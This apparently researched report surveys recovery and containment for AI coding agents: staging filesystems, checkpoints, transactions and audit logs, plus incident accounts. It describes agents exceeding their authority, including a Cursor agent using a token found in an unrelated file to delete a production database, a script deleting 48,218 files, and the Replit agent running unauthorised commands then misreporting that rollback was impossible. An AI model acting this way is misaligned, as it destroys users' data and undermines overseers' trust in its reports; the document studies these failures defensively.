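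Testing can also show which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a system that removes the permissions a project's rules request for an agent, one at a time, and reruns the task after each removal. If the agent still finishes, it probably didn't need that permission. This takes many runs, so it suits tasks that recur. A permission that matters only in rare circumstances could also look unnecessary.

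Agents also tend to use more authority than they need when they have a choice. The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 scenarios in which either a weaker or a stronger tool can do the job, and six of the eleven agents tested chose the stronger one in more than 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that agents choose the stronger tool more often after the weaker one fails temporarily.

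Tu and Tu tried to train this tendency out of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They rated each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. For each kind, the authority used in a run is the highest rating of any action in it. They also set a level that was sufficient for each task, and calculated

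excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)

separately for each kind. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, reading the report produces no excess, but editing the program does. Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and penalised excess. A program checked each command before it ran and again from its observed effects, so the model couldn't avoid a penalty by making a command look harmless.

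After training on 1,500 tasks, the model attempted 500 new ones, each four or eight times. The share of runs that finished the task without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, while the share that finished with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Most of the 34-point improvement therefore came from finishing more tasks, and only about 4 points came from avoiding excess authority.

The headline result also comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run scored 97.6% and the other two scored about 86%. Tu and Tu wrote both the training and test tasks and used the same simulated environment for both, so the model may perform worse in real projects. They recommend using this training alongside sandboxes and permission checks, because even the trained model sometimes exceeded its authority.

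## Undoing changes on the local machine

A sandbox that lets an agent change a project also lets the agent wreck it. How much the user can restore afterward depends on what the command changed and what someone had saved beforehand.

### What complete recovery means

The state that a command can change has three parts:

state = (files, processes, remote systems)

A command can affect files on the local disk, processes running on the machine (including everything they hold in memory), and remote systems such as databases, cloud servers and other people's inboxes. Recovery is complete if all three end up as they would have been had the command never run. Otherwise, it is partial.

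The definition refers to the state the machine would be in if the command had never run, rather than its state just before the command, because other work may have happened since. If an agent damages a folder at 10:00 and the user notices at noon, restoring the whole disk to its 9:59 state repairs the folder but also discards two hours of the user's edits. Zhong and colleagues raise this objection to filesystems that can only roll back everything at once.

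Restoring one part can also make it inconsistent with the others. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) describes two such mismatches on a single machine. If a tool restores only the files, a running program still holds in memory the contents of files that no longer exist. If it restores only the program, the program continues with files that have changed since it last read them. For example, if an agent installs a package, loads it into a running Python session and then rolls back the disk, the session keeps working because the package is already in memory. The error appears only when someone restarts the session. A similar mismatch can occur over a network. If a command updates both a program and its remote database, restoring only the program leaves old code running against new tables.

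Many agent systems restore only files. SWE-agent and OpenHands, for example, reset the project with git, which loses the state of running processes, such as a half-finished debugging session. Dong and colleagues point out that recovering that state requires repeating every earlier action from the start.

### Five ways to keep an old version

Five methods of keeping old versions come up in this work, and they protect against different losses.

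- A backup is a copy on another disk or machine, usually made on a schedule. It survives the loss of the original but lacks any work done since the last copy.
- Version control, which usually means git, keeps the versions that someone chose to commit. It skips files on the project's ignore list, often the ones with passwords or large amounts of data. It stores the history in `.git`, an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.
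- A snapshot preserves a folder, a disk or a whole machine as it was at one moment, whether or not anyone thought that moment worth keeping. It is often on the same disk as the original, so it is quick to make but no help if the disk fails.
- Staging leaves the real files alone and keeps the agent's changes somewhere else until someone accepts them.
- A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. It needs a rule for deciding when to cancel.

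### The loss of 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. The details below rest on his account alone. He later deleted the post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls the file deletion alleged in its headline.

The developer gave the agent eleven repair jobs on his software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The usual script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

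The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. These junctions pointed to the live project. volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent's script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, a different kind of pointer, but did follow junctions. TechRadar's first article gives a slightly different explanation, in which the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. On either account the script went through the junctions and deleted 55,550 files, of which it should have deleted 7,332:

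55,550 − 7,332 = 48,218

The deletion also removed the file versions stored in `.git`, the records of which version each branch pointed to, and git's logs. The index, git's list of tracked files, still had 7,221 paths, but the files' contents were gone. Unlike most agents in the 290 reports, this one noticed the damage and told the developer, "stop and read this. I broke something."

Other safeguards would have saved different amounts:

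| Safeguard | What it would have saved | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Local git history | Nothing | Everything |
| Remote repository | Files tracked by git, as of the last upload | Untracked files and later work |
| Snapshot that the script could not reach | All files, including the git history | Work done after the snapshot |
| Staging of every file the script could reach | All files | Nothing, if someone rejected the deletions |

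Commenters told the developer he should have used GitHub as a "save button", and he admitted he had not been using it properly. But a remote repository might have saved only a minority of the files, because the 7,221 paths in the index come to about 15% of the number deleted. The deleted files presumably also include those the script removed from `.git`. The rest would have been untracked and, since the project analyses years of market data, may well have included that data.

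A snapshot would have covered those files too. Some commenters suggested Windows Shadow Copy, which keeps earlier states of a disk outside its normal folders, but nobody has reported whether the developer had any shadow copies. The developer would have lost the least with staging, but only if it covered both the live project and the mirror, because staging the mirror alone would not have held back deletions that followed a junction out of it. With the whole disk staged, the developer could have reviewed a list of 55,550 deletions for a job that required 7,332.

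### Checkpoints built into harnesses

Claude Code has an undo feature called checkpointing, but it would not have helped here. It saves files before the built-in tools edit them, but does not track changes made by shell commands, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which covers the version for developers who build their own agents, says that it tracks changes made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools, but not those made by commands such as `sed -i`. If the agent created its cleanup script with the Write tool, rewinding would have removed the script but restored none of the files the script deleted.

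Within that limit, checkpoints are convenient. A session can have several, so a user can discard the tests an agent wrote in its second turn and keep the code it reorganised in its first. But checkpoints don't cover opaque shell commands, for which an undo would be most useful.

Several other harnesses save the project in a "shadow" git repository, separate from the user's own. Gemini CLI makes a checkpoint when the user approves a tool that modifies files, such as `write_file`. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that restoring a checkpoint returns all the project's files to their saved state, restores the conversation, and proposes the original tool call again. Because the checkpoint covers the whole project, restoring it should also undo later changes made by shell commands, but the user also loses any good work done since then. The feature is off by default.

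Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, also makes checkpoints when commands run, so the user has a restore point close to each command. Its checkpoints record deleted, renamed and binary files as well as text edits. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes an experimental, opt-in feature in another command-line agent. The feature tracks changes during each turn of a conversation and lets the user compare two states.

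A shadow repository would survive the deletion of the project's own `.git` unless the command also deleted the shadow copy. Gemini CLI keeps its copy in the user's home directory, according to *Checkpointing*, a page in the documentation of openCLI, a program derived from it. An `rm -rf ~` would therefore delete the project and its checkpoints. Shadow repositories also cover only the project, but 42% of the reports Zhong and colleagues analysed involved harm outside it. None of these features restores a running process.

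### Keeping the new version apart, or the old one

An undo feature that also covers shell commands has to work in the filesystem, where it can either hold back the new version of a file or save the old one.

An overlay filesystem stores the agent's changes in a writable layer over the real files, which stay unchanged until the changes are committed. When a command modifies a file, the overlay writes the new version to the layer. If a command deletes a file, the overlay adds a marker that hides the original. The agent's commands work with a combined view of the layer and the real files. Committing applies the layer's changes to the real filesystem, and aborting discards the layer.

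Gyawali and colleagues find this awkward for everyday use. Other programs can't see the changes until the user commits them, and after that the user can no longer undo them. If the user leaves many commands uncommitted, the layers pile up, and the system has to search through them one by one to find a file.

Their design for NaSh, a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, therefore uses what they call an inverse overlay. A command changes the real files immediately, and the system keeps the old versions in a separate layer. Committing discards the old versions, and aborting restores them. Because the current files are always in their normal place, a long history takes up disk space but does not slow down reading. The system could discard the oldest layers automatically when the disk fills up.

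This suits mistakes that people discover late. A user could undo one command from last week and keep everything since, or restore a single file. But later work may depend on what the user undoes. If one command installs a package and a later one installs another package that depends on it, undoing only the first leaves the package manager in an inconsistent state. NaSh could detect simpler conflicts by giving each file a version number and checking whether a later command had changed it. It could not easily detect the package conflict, because that would require tracing which files every program reads and some knowledge of how each program interprets them.

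If the agent deletes a settings file, an overlay hides the deletion from other programs, while an inverse overlay removes the file for every program on the machine. One of those programs may then fail or write new files before anyone undoes the deletion. An overlay is therefore safer when other programs rely on the same files, but an inverse overlay is the better choice if the user wants the agent's results straight away. Gyawali and colleagues proposed NaSh as a design and did not report any tests.

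### Rolling back when a command fails

Both designs leave the decision to the user. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tried to automate it with a transaction around each command. His sandbox runs harmless commands such as `ls` directly and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command exits with a nonzero code, the sandbox restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

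This rule works for a package installation that fails halfway, but not for most of the accidents described so far, because a program that deletes the wrong files without hitting an error returns 0. If the cleanup script in the September case finished normally, Yan's sandbox would have discarded the copy the user needed. The rule would also roll back a test run that correctly found a bug, because test programs normally return a non-zero code when a test fails.

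Yan reports that, in 20 attempts of each kind, the sandbox ran all the read-only commands, blocked all the listed destructive ones, rolled back all the failures and kept all the valid changes. These results confirm that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show how often an exit code correctly indicates success or failure. The tests also used a very small language model, with about 26 million parameters.

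The reported cost is also wrong. Yan timed a package installation in a project of about 250 MB. It took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. He gives the overhead as 14.5%, but his own times imply

(6.51 − 4.69) / 4.69 ≈ 39%

Copying the project took most of the extra 1.82 seconds. If copying time grows in proportion to project size, a 25 GB project would add about three minutes to every command that the sandbox did not classify as harmless.

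### How YoloFS stages changes

YoloFS avoids copying the project. Like an overlay, it leaves the real files alone until the user commits, but it covers the entire filesystem and stores changes in a different way. Ordinary overlays arrange their stored files in the same folder structure as the originals, so renaming an original file means copying all of it to its new place in the layer. For a large file that is slow, although not a byte of its contents has changed. Zhong and colleagues keep contents and paths apart, using three structures:

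- The file store is a single folder that contains every new or changed file under a number.
- The override tree, which the kernel holds in memory, records where the contents of each changed path now are. A path can lead to a numbered file in the store, to a file or folder in the real filesystem, or to nothing.
- The journal is a file on disk to which the kernel adds a line whenever the override tree changes.

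Their example starts with a folder `a` that contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent's commands make six system calls:

| System call | Change to the override tree | Journal entry |
|---|---|---|
| Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` leads to stored file 1 | Stage |
| Write to `a/x` | None | None |
| Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing | Delete |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to stored file 1, `a/x` to nothing | Rename |
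| Create folder `c` | `c` leads to stored folder 2 | Stage |
| Rename folder `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the real folder `a`, and `a` leads to nothing | Rename |

The second call needs no entry because the new text goes straight into stored file 1. In the last call, the entries for `x` and `y` move with their folder. The agent now finds two files, `c/b/y` with the new text and `c/b/z` with its old contents, which YoloFS reads from the real `a/z`. On the real disk, `a` and its three files are unchanged.

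For the review, a separate program replays the journal to work out the net changes. In this example, `a` became `c/b`, `x` was deleted and `y` was modified. The user can commit the changes, abort them or leave them for later, but the agent can't commit or abort them. The journal and the stored files are on disk, so YoloFS can rebuild the staged state after a crash.

### Going back by one command

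YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to its journal, so the user can reject part of a session without rejecting all of it. If a later command writes to a file stored before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. Each journal entry also records what its path pointed to before the change, so YoloFS can list one command's effects without replaying the whole session. The agent receives this list after every command.

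If the list shows a mistake, the agent can "travel" to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS replays the journal up to that marker and gives the kernel the resulting override tree. Unlike a rollback in ZFS, this keeps the abandoned part of the journal, so the record of the mistake survives. The agent can also travel forward. For example, if it goes back past its second command, starts again and then finds that the second command was fine, it can travel to the end of that command. YoloFS then removes the newer attempt from the current state and restores the older one.

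### What YoloFS costs

Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, and with OverlayFS, the overlay filesystem built into Linux. They read and wrote a 1 GB file already in the staging area. YoloFS stayed within 2% of Ext4's speed in every test. OverlayFS was 12% to 23% slower than Ext4 at writing and at reading data already in memory.

OverlayFS became slower at creating files and reading untouched ones with each snapshot, and failed altogether at about 50. YoloFS did not slow down at these operations, because the kernel checks only the current override tree, however long the journal is. Committing does take longer as snapshots accumulate.

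In a more realistic test, the researchers built the Linux kernel and worked through a series of patches, searching, editing, rebuilding and committing to git each time. YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files to the real disk. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS.

When a command first opens a real file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store. The 1 GB test did not include this copy because the test file was already in the store. YoloFS copies the file again when a command reopens it after a snapshot. This hardly matters for source code, but an agent that makes small changes to a 50 GB database file, one command at a time, could fill a disk.

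### Eleven commands with hidden damage

A list of effects is useful only if the agent reacts to it. Zhong and colleagues tested this with eleven tasks. In each, the user asked for a routine job, such as cleaning up build files or running a linter (a program that checks code for likely errors), and the command for that job also did hidden damage. The destructive code was in a readable script in three tasks, in a script called by a Makefile in three, at the end of a longer chain in two, and in a compiled program in three. The agent was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and nobody told it to watch for destructive changes.

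Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program, found the problem and asked the user. Copilot also did damage in ten and asked in one. Gemini did damage in nine and failed to run the command in two.

With YoloFS, no damage reached the real files, and in eight tasks the agent undid the damage without help. In one, a command that was supposed to format code also deleted two documents and rewrote two source files. The agent saw the list of changes, inspected them and restored the snapshot before reading the script. In another, a compiled linter deleted two files. The agent could not read the program, but it found deletion "unusual for a linting tool" and restored the snapshot.

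In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted `src/`. The agent mentioned the deletion but took it to be a normal part of deploying.
- An installation script replaced `config.json` and the password file `.env` with standard production settings. The agent found the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation".
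- A compiled program for fixing configuration files reset two of them. The agent read both and took the changes for the fixes it had been asked to make.

In all three failures, the damage resembled what the command's name suggested it would do. Installers normally write settings and deployment scripts normally move code around, whereas linters don't delete files, so a deletion by a linter stands out. How well the command hid its workings does not explain the failures, because the three cases involve a readable script, a Makefile and a compiled program, and the agent caught other damage from commands of each kind.

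In the two cases with settings files, the agent also seems to have judged the new contents on their own. The new settings were good, but the harm came from overwriting the old ones. Comparing the two versions would have given the agent a better chance of avoiding this, but it would still have needed to know whether the user valued the old settings, and the task description didn't include that. For `src/`, the agent could have avoided the harm without a comparison by assuming that people who deploy a program usually want to keep its source code.

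A user reviewing the staged changes would probably notice that `src/` was gone. The replaced passwords would be easier to miss, especially in a long list. These projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, a size Zhong and colleagues chose to make unexpected effects easier to detect, while the kernel test ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. Eleven tasks are also too few to establish a rate. When Wu and colleagues tested another agent on 102 similar tasks, damage remained in the staged files in 35.3% of them.

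### Restoring processes along with files

YoloFS doesn't save running programs. If a command starts a server and the agent then returns to an earlier state, the server keeps running with whatever it has in memory. DeltaBox restores files and running programs together. It is designed mainly for speed, because some agents try many solutions to a problem and return to an earlier point whenever one fails, and because training a model can involve starting dozens of copies from the same point.

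DeltaBox runs the agent in a microVM and saves the state of its files and processes between actions. To save the files, it freezes the current writable layer of an overlay and puts a new one on top, without closing files that programs have open. To save the processes, it makes a frozen duplicate that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something, so making it takes very little copying. In the background, DeltaBox also writes the processes to disk, in case it later has to drop the duplicate to free memory.

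DeltaBox makes a checkpoint available only when its saved files and processes come from the same moment. To restore the checkpoint, it switches the files first and then resumes the processes, so no program runs on files from a different point in time.

Dong and colleagues compare this with other ways of saving an agent's environment. They measured the values in the last three rows on software repair tasks, while the earlier rows give typical ranges. E2B and CubeSandbox are sandboxes that save a whole virtual machine.

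| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (a second working copy) | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes | No |
| Docker commit and restart | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM disk snapshot | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | No | Yes |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Yes | Yes |
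| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

DeltaBox is fast because each step changes little. On average, a step altered about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox saves while the language model is working on its next reply, so the agent doesn't have to wait. If DeltaBox has dropped the duplicate, it restores from disk in about 9 milliseconds.

Someone who runs one agent and wants protection from accidents could tolerate a delay of a second per command, so existing virtual machine sandboxes already offer joint recovery that is fast enough. DeltaBox also lacks some features such a user needs. Zhong and colleagues note that it does not show what each command did to the files, so the user or the agent has to find out some other way when a rollback is necessary. To save space, it also deletes checkpoints that the search for a solution can no longer return to, but a person who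 discovers damage a day later might want them.

Even a joint checkpoint covers only the local machine, so restoring it can't take back data that a remote service has already received. DeltaBox keeps the agent's connections to its language model in a separate program outside the checkpoint, because duplicating a process in the middle of a network exchange is unsafe.

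## Actions that cannot be undone

What a user can do about a change on another company's computers depends on the kind of action:

- An action is reversible if a later action can return everything it changed to the state it would otherwise have been in.
- It is compensable if a later action, known as a compensating action, can offset the harm but leaves some cost or trace behind.
- It is irreversible if nobody can restore or offset what it changed once it has taken effect.
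- It is delayable if a safety layer can hold it back until someone has checked the rest of the task.

"Delayable" describes the time before an action takes effect, and the other terms describe the time after. An action can therefore be both delayable and irreversible, as most emails are.

| Action | Can a safety layer hold it back? | What is possible afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a local file | Yes, by staging the deletion | Reversible if another copy survives, otherwise irreversible |
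| Renting a server | Only if the rest of the task can wait for it | Compensable: shutting it down stops the charges but doesn't refund the hours used |
| Sending an email | Yes | Irreversible once someone has read it, though a correction may limit the harm |
| Deleting a remote database | Yes, if the request passes through the safety layer | Reversible while the provider keeps a copy, otherwise irreversible |
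| Disclosing a secret | Yes, if the safety layer recognises it | Compensable for a password, irreversible for a medical record |

Replacing a leaked password stops anyone from using it again, but it doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Whether a remote database can be restored depends on the provider's settings, which the user may not know until they need to restore it.

### The PocketOS deletion

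Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. The database was hosted by a company called Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page gives the date of the deletion as 24 April 2026.

The fullest account comes from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the live service, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that Railway attaches to a service. This required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

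The agent then ran a single `curl` command, which sent a web request calling `volumeDelete`, an operation in Railway's API. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production data, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume. The command's text showed that it would delete a volume, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, with no sign that it held live data.

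When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken a standing rule against destructive commands. The quoted rule is about git commands, so read literally it didn't cover a request to Railway. The explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an angry customer.

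The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and email confirmations.

### Where the accounts differ

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company has since recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The OECD's incident register entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", which fits Crane's post better than the final outcome.

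The two accounts also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they were gone and quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable. He adds that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, but doesn't say which copy it used.

Crane claims that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, some limited to one project, but concedes that this token covered the whole account and that Railway hadn't made it obvious which type to choose.

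Cursor's position appears in these accounts only as Crane presents it. He quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but doesn't say whether he had turned those guardrails on. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports his allegation that Cursor's safety claims are false.

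### What would have saved the database

Restoring a local snapshot would not have recovered the database, because `curl` ran on the developer's computer but the deletion happened on Railway's servers. A closed network like CAPER's would have blocked the request, but it would also have blocked any legitimate work on those servers.

A narrower token might have prevented the deletion, depending on its limits. Railway's customers can tie a token to one environment, and a token for the staging environment presumably couldn't have deleted a production volume. But PocketOS needed its token to manage web domains, probably for the live service, and a token for the production environment might still have allowed deletions there. Crane asks for tokens that are also limited by operation. The agent couldn't have deleted the volume with a token that could only change domains.

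Delayed deletion would have left time to recover the volume, whichever token was used. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted through its website, but erased one deleted through the API immediately. The company knew about this difference before the PocketOS deletion. The help request *PostgresSQL Volume lost* describes how, eleven days earlier, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API call while trying to fix a database that wouldn't start. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

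Railway has since extended the delay to the API and the backups. Two days is enough if the user notices at once, as Crane did, but a database deleted on a Friday afternoon could be permanently erased before anyone looks for it on Monday.

Separate backups would have protected against a late discovery too. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes an option that continuously copies a database's log of changes to a separate storage bucket, from which the customer can rebuild the database as it was at a chosen moment. That option would probably have reduced the loss from three months to minutes, as long as the agent's token couldn't also delete the bucket.

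Crane also wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, among other options, but an agent could do that. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on Brian Lovin's website predicts that agents will automate such steps and concludes that permissions have to be the solution. A code sent to the owner's phone would be harder to get around. Few people delete production databases often enough to develop approval fatigue, so the owner would probably read the message.

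### Undo and damage confinement

The provider controls all of these protections. Researchers have also tried to make outside actions safer from the user's side, starting with *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *GoEX* argues that people can judge an action's result more easily than the code that will produce it, so its system runs the action first and lets the user undo it if the result is wrong.

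For a request to a web service, GoEX looks for a matching undo request in a table. If it finds none, it asks a language model to write one, then records whether the undo worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once. Even one mistake could be unacceptable for a production database, so developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the requests listed there. Undo requests must also be precise. To undo a Slack message, for example, GoEX has to delete that message and no others.

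Deleting the Slack message is a compensating action by the definitions above, since colleagues may already have read it. GoEX can undo an email deletion better, because it can save a copy of the email first. In databases that support transactions, it can leave the change uncommitted until the user decides whether to keep it.

For actions that it can't undo, GoEX limits the services the agent can use, an approach Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. If the user asks for a Slack message, the agent receives the Slack credential but not the one for the user's bank. GoEX chooses which credentials to provide by searching the request for the service's name, which is crude because a request can name a service without authorising every action on it. GoEX also runs the agent's code in a container with only the files the code needs. The container might have kept the PocketOS token out of reach,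 but only if the token wasn't in one of those files.

Patil and colleagues built GoEX but did not measure how often its undo requests worked.

### Atomix

A runtime can also hold an action back until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime in which each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies the resources a call touches and classifies its effects. The runtime makes reversible calls immediately and undoes them if the task fails. It holds irreversible calls, and any others that can wait, until the transaction commits.

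In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The email call goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls `send_email`. The adapter classifies the call as irreversible, so Atomix holds the email and returns a placeholder reply saying that it is in the queue. Atomix made the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, and the agent already has the real confirmations.
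2. When the agent has finished this phase of the task, the harness seals the transaction, after which nobody can add actions to it.
3. Atomix waits for earlier work on the same bookings to finish. Each transaction *T* has a number, *e*(*T*), that gives its place in the order. For each resource *r*, such as the hotel booking, frontier(*r*) records how far along that order work on *r* has progressed. Atomix can commit *T* only when frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource that *T* has read or changed.
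4. It checks that nothing the agent read has changed in the meantime.
5. If all is well, Atomix sends the email and treats the bookings as final. If the flight booking failed, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

In the four-way classification, the bookings are compensable, since the hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and the email is delayable.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which an email should not have been sent because something had gone wrong. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes, such as a failed tool or outdated information.

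| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool classified wrongly | 300 |

For any one cause, each method always or never sent the email, so the 500 trials are closer to five distinct tests than to 500. Two older transaction methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. In 500 further cases where the email should have gone out, every method sent it.

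A second test used customer service tasks and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. GPT-4.1 with Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicate or half-finished changes. Restoring a checkpoint did about as well, with 16, so Atomix's advantage over checkpoints comes from how it handles the emails. The other methods finished at most 2 tasks.

Atomix doesn't check whether an action is sensible. In another test, it committed all 22 transactions that broke a task rule, and it stopped them only after the researchers added a separate check. It also covers only calls that go through an adapter. The PocketOS agent sent its request with `curl`, so Atomix would have needed an adapter that could recognise a Railway deletion inside a shell command. If a transaction contains two emails and the second fails permanently, Atomix can't take back the first, but it reports which one was sent.

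### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of how the steps of a task combine. In its example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message to the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they could put the key in a Slack channel.

Cordon handles the Slack message in three phases:

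1. **Prepare.** Cordon puts the message in an outbox, together with its destination and a record of the results it came from. It has already noted that the logs contained a secret and that the summary came from the logs. The repair note exists only in a shadow copy of the project.
2. **Validate.** Cordon follows the chain from logs to summary to message. Its rules forbid any such chain from a secret to a destination without authorisation, even if the key no longer appears in the message word for word.
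3. **Commit or abort.** If the channel has authorisation, Cordon saves the note in the real project and sends the message. Otherwise it discards both.

This catches a key that someone has encoded or reworded, which a search for the key itself would miss. But a harmless summary of the same logs has the same chain, so Cordon could also stop messages that contain no secret.

In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an unprotected agent took the harmful action in all 45 risky tasks that Chen and colleagues wrote. They also built simple versions of existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, which stopped 14 of the actions in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Its advantage is probably smaller than these results suggest, because its designers wrote both the tasks and the competing defences, and the tasks involve the risks its rules cover.

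The agent completed 90.0% of a set of ordinary customer service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it completed all of a set of ordinary command-line tasks either way. Cordon therefore didn't obstruct this work, though the benchmarks don't show whether it would hold up harmless messages built from sensitive files. On the risky tasks, when the user approved every action that Cordon flagged for approval, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for the user.

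Chen and colleagues also ran 15 trials in which a scripted agent damaged local files. Work could continue in all 15 trials after Cordon's rollback, and in 12 after the most thorough git reset, which doesn't restore every file permission.

Cordon's guarantees don't cover actions whose effects it can't observe, such as those of an unsupported plugin. It either blocks these actions or records them for later repair. Shell commands have no network access by default, which would have stopped the PocketOS request. If a tool needs the network, Cordon restricts it to approved hosts and records the traffic. A `curl` request to an approved host could therefore still take effect before validation.

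### Waiting for commit, and needing an answer now

The case for holding outside effects until commit is that cancelling an unsent request is easy and certain to work, while repairing the effects of a sent one depends on someone else's systems and goodwill. Mistakes also tend to become evident late, for example when a later step fails or the user spots a wrong recipient in the list of pending messages. Holding usually adds only a short delay, and few notification emails are so urgent that a minute matters.

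The delay helps only if someone or something checks the action before it is sent. In the PocketOS case, the agent had chosen the deletion as its solution, so a runtime that commits whenever every step succeeds would have held the request and then sent it.

A more basic problem is that many tasks can't continue without the real response. An agent that rents a server needs its address before it can install anything on it, and a "queued" placeholder doesn't contain one. The agent would have to stop or make up an address. Atomix avoids this problem with its bookings by making them immediately and cancelling them if necessary. However, a hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people can see and act on a booking before Atomix cancels it.

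Service providers could help by offering dry runs, which Patil and colleagues recommend. A dry run shows what a request would do without doing it, so the agent could learn that a deletion would succeed and the user could see which database it would remove. A dry run can't provide results that depend on the real action, such as the address of a new server or a customer's answer to an email.

If an agent has to email a customer a question and use the answer to finish its task, no runtime can hold the email until the task is complete or take it back afterwards. The user can split the task, approving everything up to the email and treating the rest as a new transaction. But they then have to approve the email before seeing how the task turns out, and aborting the second transaction won't undo the first.

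## Keeping evidence of what the agent did

Even when nobody can take back an email or restore a database, the people affected still need to find out what happened. They may have to tell customers what was lost, work out whether an attacker was involved, or settle who pays.

Evidence here means a record that lets someone who distrusts the agent establish what happened. A debugging log, by contrast, helps developers find faults in software they trust, so it can leave out who approved a command, and old entries can be overwritten without much loss. The agent's own account, which the model writes afterwards when asked, may be accurate, but a distrustful reader can't tell from the text alone.

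Claude Code's harness records tool calls in a session log, so the log doesn't depend on the model's description of them. But the agent's shell commands can normally edit or delete the log.

### The Replit agent's account of its deletion

The Replit deletion of July 2025, the model for the `make test` experiment described earlier, shows how far an agent's account can be trusted. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's agent when it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked at empty query results. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

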